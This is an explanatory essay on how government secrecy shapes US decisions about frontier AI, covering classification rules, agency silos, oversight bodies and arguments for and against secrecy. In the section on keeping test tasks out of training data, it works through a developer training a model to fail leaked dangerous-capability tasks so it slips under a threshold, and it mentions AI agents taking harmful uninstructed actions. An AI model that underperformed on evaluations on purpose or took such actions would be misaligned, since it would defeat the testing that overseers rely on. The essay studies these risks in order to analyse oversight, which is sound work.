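# Government secrecy and the quality of decisions on advanced AI

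## What governments keep secret about advanced AI, and who is meant to check them

Governments hold a lot of unpublished information about advanced AI. Some test frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time) before companies release them. Governments also collect intelligence on what rival countries are building, and their armed forces and spy agencies use the models. Officials rely on this material when they decide, for example, how widely a company should release a new model. Legislators, auditors, judges and others are meant to check such decisions, but few can read everything the officials read.

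Some secret information is classified, which means a government has formally marked it as harmful to national security if disclosed, and only authorised people may see it. Other information is unclassified, but officials or companies choose not to release it. An official who leaks a classified test result may go to prison, but one who hands out an unclassified policy paper usually breaks no secrecy law. Most of the recent decisions on frontier models that raise secrecy problems are American, so the American rules are a sensible place to start.

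### One document, from marking to reading

If an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, wrote a ten-page document on how well an unreleased model breaks into computer networks, the rules laid out in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (Goitein, 2023) would apply to that document. The statement is her testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the Brennan Center for Justice. She argues for less secrecy, but her account of the rules follows the executive order that governs them, which President Obama issued in 2009.

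Before an analyst writes up a secret result, an official has already decided that results of that kind need protection. The president delegates the power to classify to certain officials, of whom there were 1,491 in 2021. The official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm national security and that the information falls into a listed category. The categories are wide; one covers scientific and technological matters "relating to the national security". The official must be able to describe the damage but does not have to do so, and normally nobody reviews the decision. Information is classified as Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official also sets a date on which the classification ends, by default after ten years and at most after 25.

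Almost all marking is what officials call derivative classification, in which an analyst looks up the subject in a classification guide and copies the marking across. In the 2017 fiscal year, the last with public figures when Goitein testified, agencies made a little over 50,000 original decisions and nearly 50 million derivative ones. They also had more than 2,000 guides, some so vague that analysts have to use judgement, though in theory they decide nothing. The Pentagon concedes that the results are unreliable. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the deputy secretary complained in October 2026 of "incorrect classifications" and ordered a trial of AI tools to help with the marking.

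To read the report, a specialist at the Commerce Department who is advising on the same model needs a security clearance, an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. More than four million people have one. An official at the agency must also agree that she needs the report for her assigned work, a rule known as need-to-know. If the report is in a compartment, a subset of classified information open only to people named on its access list, she can't read it until someone adds her name, even if she has a Top Secret clearance. There are many compartments; in 2011 the Pentagon's list of code names for its most restricted programmes ran to 300 pages. She may also never ask for the report because she doesn't know it exists.

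A member of the public can ask the agency to review a document for declassification or request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to exemptions. Without such a request, Goitein considers a review highly unlikely before the 25-year mark, which for a report written in 2026 would be 2051. Declassification is then nominally automatic under the order, but agencies still insist on reviewing the records, and nine categories are exempt. The Pentagon alone has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages, according to ExecutiveGov.

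### The kinds of secret material

Capability test results are the kind of secret most specific to AI. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, agencies led by the NSA build a benchmark, a set of capability tests, whose tasks and scoring are classified, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Testers also have a reason to hide test questions that doesn't depend on national security, since a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards agency, started a testbed in July 2026 that scores models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

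Governments have long kept their intelligence on foreign programmes secret, and that intelligence now covers AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the intelligence agencies to give priority to foreign AI, from chips and models to other governments' AI policies. The instruction is public, but most of the findings are not, because a finding can reveal how an agency obtained it. The State Department is to work out which findings to share with allies.

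A third category of secret material concerns the government's own use of AI. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The CIA plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" that help draft and edit judgements and pick out trends for review, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). Officials announce such programmes in outline but tend not to disclose how often the tools are wrong or whether anyone catches the errors.

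Governments also hold some companies' secrets. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to trusted partners. Firms normally share unreleased products only under a nondisclosure agreement, and trade secrets are exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The public cannot see which confidentiality terms apply to these models because the framework for the arrangement is unpublished.

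That framework is also the clearest example of an unclassified rule that officials keep secret. The White House finished it by the August 2026 deadline but would not disclose its contents, The Next Web reported, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A nonprofit sued for the related records and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

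The same information can be several of these kinds of secret. For example, a company's score on a classified test of an unreleased model is both a national security secret and a trade secret, so declassifying it would not by itself make it public.

### The exemption for national security systems

The United States requires most agencies to tell the public how they use AI. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to post inventories of their AI uses by 28 January 2026. The resulting list has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) defines "high-impact" AI as AI that could affect people's rights or safety. For high-impact uses already in full operation, agencies must state whether they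 tested the system beforehand, whether anyone independent reviewed it, and whether a person harmed by its output can appeal.

The disclosure rules are fairly strict. Agencies may omit an entry from the public version where disclosure law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment or conceal a violation of law. If an agency has waived a safeguard for an omitted entry, it must still publish the number of waivers.

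The inventory rules do not cover the uses where secrecy matters most. They exempt AI that is part of a "national security system" and any AI within the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department files no inventory under the guidance, even for systems with no military function, though it must report waivers. The statutory definition of a national security system covers systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, those critical to military or intelligence missions, and those that handle classified information. A 2024 Just Security analysis called the definition extremely broad and its limits unclear, and said it could cover domestic surveillance and immigration enforcement as well as military targeting.

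OMB (2024) based the exemption on the laws under which it was writing the rules, not on a finding that disclosure would do harm. When members of the public objected to an earlier version, it replied that those laws made it inappropriate to include national security systems, but agreed that someone should manage their risks. For a while, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, a framework from the Biden administration, had agencies catalogue and monitor high-impact AI inside those systems.

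NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden memorandum and its "associated guidance", which on a natural reading includes that framework. In its place, NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Neither seems to have been announced, though a classified annex could exist without public notice. The budget office is to write the policy with the Committee on National Security Systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* gives that committee four members, three of whom represent the military or the intelligence agencies, so the main users of these systems will have a large part in writing their own rules.

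The White House memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, requires testing, holds commanders responsible, and calls for the new policy to match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's commitments to civil liberties as lip service, which somewhat undersells the text. But these commitments are principles, and until the policy appears, outsiders have no published procedure for these systems against which to check what an agency did.

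### The overseers

An overseer, here, is any body charged with checking an agency. Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an essay on AI in national security, counts Congress, the courts, inspectors general, the executive branch's own lawyers and whistleblowers among them. Audit offices and review boards belong on the list too. On paper their powers are considerable:

- Legislative committees can call witnesses and subpoena documents, and by statute the president must keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. Subpoenas in practice belong to the majority. When two senior Democrats on House committees wanted to know about AI in presidential and military decisions, they could only write and ask for a closed-door briefing, as FedScoop reported in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Their party takes control of both chambers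 in January 2027.
- Inspectors general work inside agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency head. They may read their own agency's records, classified ones included. The heads of some security agencies can stop an inquiry on national security grounds, and must then tell Congress.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, has a legal right to agency records and can sue to get them. It cannot sue over records of foreign intelligence work.
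- Courts act only when someone brings a case. A judge may then read classified documents in private, and the government may argue that a case would expose state secrets and should not go on. A special court that approves intelligence surveillance works mostly in secret, but the government must review its significant opinions for release.
- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can demand classified records from any agency. Its mandate is counterterrorism, so much of the material on frontier models falls outside it.

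Other democracies divide the work differently. In Britain, for instance, a committee of parliamentarians shares it with a commissioner who is a senior judge.

None of these bodies is dedicated to AI. Some Democrats favour a special committee, but incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The body with the most obvious expertise is NIST's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its name follows an order that officials write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". However, CAISSI tests companies' models and has no power over other agencies. Its independence from the White House is also in doubt, because its officials were recently told to report informally to a White House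 office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Judging a decision when its grounds are secret

Decision quality means how well a decision used the evidence that could have been gathered in time. Judging whether secrecy makes decisions better or worse requires a standard like this one, which does not depend on luck. An official who clears a model without reading the test report has decided badly, even if the model never hurts anyone. If she reads everything available before clearing it, she has decided well, even if a flaw that no test could have found later causes harm.

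The useful comparison is between the decision officials made and the one they would have made in the same time if the relevant facts had been shared more widely. Suppose five cleared officials have 30 days to judge a model. In the alternative, they have the same 30 days, but twenty outside specialists can read the test tasks and point out mistakes. If the officials' judgement would have been better, secrecy did harm. If they would have ignored the specialists because the White House had already decided, the problem was politics. If 30 days was too short for anyone to check anything, the problem was haste. The comparison also has to include the harm that sharing can do. If one of the specialists leaks the tasks and developers train on them, later test results become less reliable, and so do the decisions based on them.

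Almost nobody can compare a decision made in secret with the one that would have been made openly, because the open decision never happened and the record of the secret one is withheld. On 3 December 2026 the White House repeated "the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies bearing on cryptography were no immediate and widespread threat, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A reader who has only that conclusion cannot tell whether it was drawn carefully from good evidence or was a guess. Where officials relied on an AI model's advice, even they may be unable to explain why the model gave it, a further difficulty that Just Security's essay calls a "double black box".

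The cases that become public are also a skewed sample, because secrecy's failures are more likely to be exposed than its successes. A disaster leads to an inquiry with the power to open files, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. When secrecy works, nothing visible happens, and the agency often has to keep the secret for it to go on working. Suppose that secrecy spoiled ten decisions and improved ten others, and that half of the failures became public but only one in ten of the successes. A historian would find five cases against secrecy and one in its favour, although it had helped as often as it had harmed.

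The bias can also run the other way. Goitein gives examples of officials who classified documents to hide misconduct or embarrassment, and such failures are the least likely to surface. Agencies can also declassify a success when it suits them. No standard correction, such as discounting every known failure by half, can therefore account for the bias. It is more useful to ask how each case became public, and whether whoever chose it could also see the cases that stayed secret.

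## How separate agencies fail to combine what they know

A government can have all the evidence it needs for a good decision and still decide badly, because the evidence is spread across several agencies that never combine it. An agency is an information silo when its relevant knowledge does not reach others who need it. Secrecy rules create many silos, but so do privacy law, incompatible computer systems and rivalry between agencies, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which of these caused a particular silo.

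### Where the knowledge gets lost

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that controls water pumps. The NSA has intercepted messages from a foreign group that wants to attack water utilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks, knows that hundreds of utilities have pumps they can't easily update. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, knows how good the model is. Each agency has reason for mild concern, but an official who knew all three facts would probably ask the company to wait.

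Agencies can fail to combine what they know before their staff ever meet. The NSA's analysts may not know that CAISI has tested the model, and CAISI's testers almost certainly don't know about the intercept. Neither agency can then ask for the other's information, let alone show a need to know it.

Even if the NSA shows the intercept to CISA, CISA may not be free to show it to CAISI. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, an agency that receives another's secrets may pass them to a third agency whose staff have the right clearances, unless the originator has marked them as needing its consent. Intelligence agencies use this marking, called originator control, to protect their sources. The official who decides whether to consent knows how a leak would harm her own agency, but she often doesn't know what the third agency already has, so she can't tell how useful the information would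 be to it.

Even if all the agencies send people to one meeting, those people will probably spend most of it on things everyone in the room already knows, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each of four people has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning any fact she has read, a fact that all four have read comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one has read. The others can also confirm a fact they share, which makes it sound more reliable than one that only a single person knows.

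Agencies may also agree with each other because they relied on the same source. If the NSA, CISA and CAISI all think a model is dangerous, but all three got the idea from the same rival company, an official who reads only their conclusions will mistake one warning for three independent ones.

### Three weak signals

A short calculation shows how much these losses matter. Suppose that a model has a 10% prior chance of being dangerous, and that officials should delay its release if that chance rises above 50%. Each of three agencies has one signal, such as a worrying test result, that is three times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe (a likelihood ratio of 3). The signals are also conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the model is dangerous, seeing one agency's signal doesn't change the chance of seeing another's.

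An agency updates on a signal by converting the prior probability to odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio, which is 3 here. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. One signal raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%, so each agency on its own would let the release go ahead. All three signals together raise them to 27 to 9, or 75%, so the officials should delay.

Agencies can't combine what they know by sharing only their conclusions. If three officials meet and each gives her estimate, all three will say 25%, and they may well be satisfied that they agree. To reach 75%, they have to tell each other what their signals were, or at least how far each signal moved them from their initial 10%.

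Pooling can also produce the opposite error. Suppose all three signals repeat one contractor's warning. The agencies then have only one piece of evidence, and the right estimate is still 25%. An official who doesn't know about the contractor will multiply as before, reach 75%, and delay a model that is probably safe.

She may suspect a common source without being sure. If a signal appears for 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and she thinks the three signals are equally likely to be independent or copies of one another, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 30%. That is much closer to the 25% for copies than to the 75% for independent signals. Three independent signals would all appear together much less often than three copies would, so the agreement is itself a reason to suspect copying. Agencies that share their warnings but hide the sources therefore lose most of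 the benefit of sharing.

### Experiments on groups and on secret labels

Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since Stasser and Titus (1985) published *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the strongest, with eight good points against four each for the other two. When every student read every fact, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, so A looked weak to each student even though the group had all the facts between them. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Discussion did not help them, since about a quarter of their members had preferred A beforehand.

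In a problem called a hidden profile, a group can find the best answer only by combining what each member alone knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies of more than 3,000 groups. They found that groups mentioned far more of the facts everyone had than the facts only one member had, a difference of about two standard deviations. They estimated that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that brought out more of their members' unique facts did better. Whether they talked face to face or through a computer made no difference.

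Secrecy can also distort how much weight people give a fact once somebody has mentioned it. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on foreign policy decisions. In one, people who had to recommend a policy gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In another, people rated documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council as better when the researchers described them as secret. In the third, people thought better of other people's decisions if those decisions rested on secret information. An official with this habit could go wrong even when working alone. If she started at a probability of 10% and treated a secret signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 as though the ratio were 9, she would reach 50% from that signal alone.

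These results may also apply to officials with security clearances. A fact that more people know has more chances to be mentioned, whether or not those people are students, and Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing Groups*, found the same preference for shared facts among hospital teams diagnosing a patient. Officials do have some advantages, since they have more than a few minutes, can send each other written reports, and usually know one another's jobs. Knowing one another's jobs seems to help. When Stewart and Stasser (1995) told group members which of them was the expert on which candidate, the groups mentioned more of the unshared facts. Compartments take this advantage away, because people in a meeting may not know that a colleague has access to a programme, let alone what she has learned from it.

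Unlike the students, who could share anything they had read, officials may be breaking the law if they share what they know in front of someone without access to it. But the researchers designed their problems so that pooling information would change the answer, and nobody knows how many real decisions are like that. In many meetings, the facts everyone has probably point to the right answer. The experiments are good evidence that groups neglect what only one member knows, but "eight times less likely" is not an estimate of how often government meetings fail.

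The evidence on secret labels applies less well to government, because the people in those experiments did not handle secrets for a living. An analyst who reads hundreds of dull secret reports may stop being impressed by them. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought the opposite, and in his memoir *Secrets* (2002) he recalls warning Henry Kissinger that people who get the highest clearances soon stop listening to anyone without them. This was only his impression, though he had seen it happen to colleagues and to himself.

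### Two inquiries, two opposite errors

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), by a bipartisan panel with access to classified files, details leads that agencies did not share. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had an American visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The Commission found that the CIA did not put either man on a watchlist until August 2001, and found no sign that the agency had told the FBI on learning of Hazmi's trip.

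A meeting in New York on 11 June 2001 failed in nearly all the ways the experiments would suggest, and in some ways they could not have suggested. A CIA analyst and an FBI analyst showed surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur to FBI agents investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole. The CIA analyst knew about the visa and the trip but did not mention them, because he thought he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed he would volunteer anything useful he knew. She had NSA reports on Mihdhar but withheld them because they could not be passed to criminal investigators without permission. The agents left without learning that a man in the photographs could enter the country.

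But secrecy between agencies explains only part of what the Commission described, because information also failed to reach people within a single agency. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned his headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August the FBI's Minneapolis office arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who was taking flying lessons, without knowing about the Phoenix memo. The Commission also found that FBI staff thought the rules separating intelligence from criminal work were stricter than they were. It identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and considered the first the most important. It criticised excessive secrecy and wanted agencies to share information by default, but did not claim that any one step would have stopped the attacks.

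The other inquiry found that agencies had shared their information and were still wrong. After American forces failed to find the expected weapons in Iraq, President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. Its *Report to the President* (2005) traces nearly everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons factories to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany code-named Curveball, who had made up his claims. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him directly. It passed his claims to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them without checking whether he was truthful.

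The Silberman-Robb Commission criticized the president's daily briefings for repeating alarming claims so often that they seemed to have many sources when they had very few. A few other informants appeared to support Curveball, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had concluded in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator too. It never withdrew his reporting, so analysts went on using it. Some CIA officers came to doubt Curveball, but Colin Powell, the secretary of state, did not hear of their doubts before he presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations in February 2003.

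Here too the commissioners blamed much besides secrecy. They thought the agencies had collected too little good information, and that analysts had assumed from the start that Iraq was hiding weapons and explained away evidence against it. They found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though their mandate did not cover how politicians used the intelligence. A sceptical analyst with no more access than her colleagues could have noticed how thin the evidence was. But she would have needed information about the source to see that the reports had one unreliable origin, and agencies protect such information more carefully than almost anything else.

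The two cases therefore need different remedies. Before September 2001, it would have helped if the CIA had told the FBI more. Before the Iraq war, sharing more of Curveball's reports would have made things worse, unless readers also learned that they all came from one man whom no American had properly questioned. An agency can often share that kind of information without naming the source, for example by giving each source a number that stays the same in every report. Neither inquiry can show how common either error is, because each was set up after a disaster.

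The problem persisted after the reforms that followed. In 2022 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system hindered timely sharing with intelligence partners, overseers and the public, and made the agencies less able to support senior officials' decisions (The Hill, *Top Biden official says information classification system undermines national security, public trust*). Haines ran the system she was criticising and had little reason to exaggerate its faults, so her letter is better evidence than the same complaint from a campaigner. But it is still an opinion about the system as a whole, and the public version, which omits the attachments, doesn't identify any decision that went wrong.

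### Who tests AI models, and who could use Mythos

American agencies divide their knowledge of AI roughly as in the water pump example. The NSA has hackers, codebreakers and intelligence on foreign attackers. The security teams of power plants, banks and similar organisations look to CISA for warnings and priorities. CAISI specialises in measurement, and in May 2026 it signed agreements to test companies' models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff can judge whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct and dangerous. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test models for such answers.

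CAISSI is also supposed to bring the other agencies together. The duties the Commerce Department lists for it include coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on how to evaluate models. No statute gives it that job, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, using the centre's earlier name. But in 2026 the White House told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies, according to Gold's August CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The centre had about 30 staff, a third as many as its British counterpart, and less than $15 million a year. A team of that size would struggle to coordinate much larger agencies even if it could attend their meetings.

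Claude Mythos Preview was an early test of these arrangements. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but kept it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios relied on unnamed sources in two reports about which agencies could use it, *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) and *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

| Agency | What it can add | Access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
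|---|---|---|
| NSA | Hacking skill, intelligence on attackers | Was using it |
| CAISSI | Expertise in measuring models | Reportedly testing it |
| CISA | Knowledge of civilian defences | None, though Anthropic had briefed it |
| Treasury | Knowledge of the financial system | Negotiating for it |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons expertise | Not named in either report |

CISA, the agency responsible for helping banks and power plants defend themselves, had to rely on a briefing, while the NSA could try the model itself. Classification doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Anthropic, a private company, chose the 40 or so organisations that got access and named only 12 of them. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, though Axios could not establish whether the turmoil there had slowed it down. The Defense Department, the NSA's parent, was arguing in court that Anthropic's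 tools threatened national security. This gave the NSA a reason not to publicise its use of one, though nobody has shown that it kept quiet for that reason.

CISA eventually got the model. By July it was running Mythos on federal code and had found a large number of flaws, according to Security Affairs' *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*, which drew on Reuters' reporting. If CISA could have started in April, the delay left those flaws open for up to three more months. It is not public how serious the flaws were or whether anyone exploited them in that time.

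### The dispute over who should lead

While agencies were seeking access, officials argued about which agency should be in charge of evaluating models. One person called it a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department and national security aides (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). The White House had proposed an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and Commerce officials resisted, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Days after CAISI published its May agreements, staff had to take the announcement down and were given no explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Gold's sources later said that the White House had wanted the announcement removed because it would conflict with a coming executive order.

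Both sides had a reasonable case. Some officials wanted to route the tests through the NSA, whose skills matter most for judging a model that can hack. Others told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be mad to deny the NSA early access and wanted Commerce involved as well. Senator Budd, a Republican, similarly asked the White House in a June letter to let the two agencies work together and to let CAISI publish what it could (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If each agency has evidence that the other lacks, the choice of lead agency matters less than whether it has to listen to the other.

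In June, Executive Order 14409 formally gave the security agencies the lead over Commerce in testing. Rosen and O'Brien explain in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the classified benchmark, while Commerce has only a right to be consulted. The Brennan Center objected that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI risk in general. It also pointed out that Commerce, despite its junior role in testing, later used its own export control authority to restrict access to Anthropic's models.

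Consultation can work well if the agencies exchange their evidence early. It can also mean that one agency sends a finished conclusion to another for comment, which in the worked example leaves everyone at 25%. The public record doesn't show which happens. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models, but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

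### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Congress created Clayton's post in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission recommended putting one person in charge of making the intelligence agencies work together. His three deputies on the task force come from the Defense Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The NSA and the health department are also represented, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of a charter that Politico obtained.

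The Force started work in mid-October with 120 days to report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so its report is due in February 2027. The White House chief of staff may extend its life or hand its functions to another agency. Two of its tasks bear directly on silos. It is to review how breaches and other incidents are reported to the government (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*) and consider whether the law should require AI companies to report them (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Scott Kupor, one of the deputies, said the Force was looking at how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

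Clayton can press the intelligence agencies to share information harder than any Commerce official could. But he also leads the side of government that wanted a larger share of the testing, and a Commerce official who loses an argument with the NSA may not see him as a neutral judge. Some Democrats worried instead about the Force's authority. Representative Lori Trahan complained that Congress had not authorised it, and a president can abolish a body that rests only on a presidential decision.

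So far the Force has mainly given other officials someone to contact. The Justice Department, for example, has set up its own task force, which is its main point of contact with Clayton's Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Nothing made public since October has changed who leads the tests or who can read the results.

The agencies have published more together, though it isn't clear that the Force deserves the credit. On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance for companies whose AI agents take harmful actions that nobody instructed. The Force was just starting then, and outside experts had already commented on a draft, so most of the work must have been done earlier. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should send any legally required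 reports to CISA and may volunteer further details to both CAISSI and the NSA. This puts CAISSI on the same footing as the NSA for receiving such details, a better position than it had in the summer. Officials who later compare the three agencies' assessments of an incident will need to know that each agency may have received the same company's account.

The same difficulty affects the government's reassuring December statement about cryptography. The National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued it jointly, without CAISSI, after studying the discoveries with the companies that made them, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Their agreement is strong evidence if each of the three tested the discoveries separately, but it is worth little more than the companies' own account if all three relied on that account. Readers cannot tell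 from the statement which happened.

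## When secrecy improves a decision

Decisions suffer when agencies keep information from each other, but sharing can also make decisions worse. Officials who defend secrecy say that it keeps useful details from rival states and criminals, and test tasks from the companies whose models the government is testing. They also say that it encourages companies and informants to report more frankly, and lets officials argue and change their minds without embarrassment. Each benefit requires hiding different things from different people, who may or may not include an overseer with a security clearance.

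### Keeping useful detail from rivals and criminals

If the NSA publishes how a new model breaks into water pumps, attackers can read it too, and may act on it before the utilities have fixed anything. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, calls this the "third-party rationale" for secrecy. Voters may reasonably choose to know less about national security so that hostile countries also know less.

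Arnold (2025), a political scientist and critic of government secrecy, made one of the stronger recent versions of this argument in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an essay for War on the Rocks. He was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to require AI companies to disclose their safety evaluations. Arnold thought this reasonable but insufficient, because disclosure does not stop spies and he doubted that any company could hold off a foreign intelligence service by itself. He feared that China would gain a decisive military and economic lead through theft. Much of his evidence came from a report by the firm Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000 and explained how hackers could work out a small model's architecture from the power its hardware consumed.

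Arnold wanted the rules to depend on how dangerous a model is. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, with minimal disclosure. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be open about safety testing, but the state would enforce secrecy for their most sensitive assets. These include new algorithms and the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. For high-risk models, he proposed government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets.

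This is a good argument for guarding weights and methods, but it doesn't justify hiding everything the government knows about a model. A spy who learns that officials cleared a model after a two-day review still can't use it without stealing the weights. Arnold's own middle tier combines secret weights with open safety testing. He doesn't discuss how clearances and compartments would affect research inside a company, where a safety team might never hear of another team's worrying result. If Chinese intelligence probably has access to some weights already, as he reports, new rules will do more to protect future models than existing ones.

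This kind of secrecy is not meant to stop cleared overseers, but every extra reader might leak. Suppose that 1,000 people can read a file and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 9.5%. Adding twenty equally discreet overseers raises this to 9.7%, and adding twenty who are ten times as likely to leak raises it to about 11%. But if only ten people could already read the file, adding twenty equally discreet overseers would triple the risk, from 0.1% to 0.3%. The argument for keeping overseers out is therefore strongest for the smallest compartments, which also have the fewest people inside to notice a mistake.

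### Keeping test tasks out of training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which may accidentally include published test tasks. A model can then score well by repeating answers from its training text. A developer can also cheat deliberately, and may want its model to score low on a test for dangerous abilities.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 hacking tasks, special rules apply to any model that solves at least half of them, and a new model would normally solve 120. If the developer obtains 50 typical tasks and trains the model to fail them, the model will solve only 60% of the other 150, or 90 tasks. That is 45% of the benchmark, so the special rules would not apply to the model even though it is as dangerous as before.

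The tasks have to stay hidden from developers, and from anyone who might pass them on, for as long as the government uses them. That doesn't require classification, since NIST keeps its testbed data from developers without classifying it. The tasks also don't need to be hidden from a congressional auditor, who doesn't train models. An outside specialist who also consults for an AI company is a harder case, although she may be the person most likely to notice a faulty task. The developer in the example needed to see the tasks themselves, and would have gained much less from knowing how many there were or what general skills they measured.

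### Getting frank reports from companies and informants

A company that finds its AI agent has broken into somebody's network may not want its customers, competitors or opponents in court to know. If its reports to the government become public, it will probably report as little as the law allows. Suppose there are 100 serious incidents a year, and companies would report 60 if reports were confidential but only 20 if they were public. Confidentiality would triple the number the government hears about. But the owner of a hacked water pump, for example, would benefit only if an agency passed on a warning.

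A legal duty to report weakens the argument for confidentiality without removing it. The law can require a company to say that an incident happened and when, but it can't easily make engineers admit that they had seen the same behaviour a month earlier and ignored it. The agencies' October guidance on incidents lets companies decide whether to share such details.

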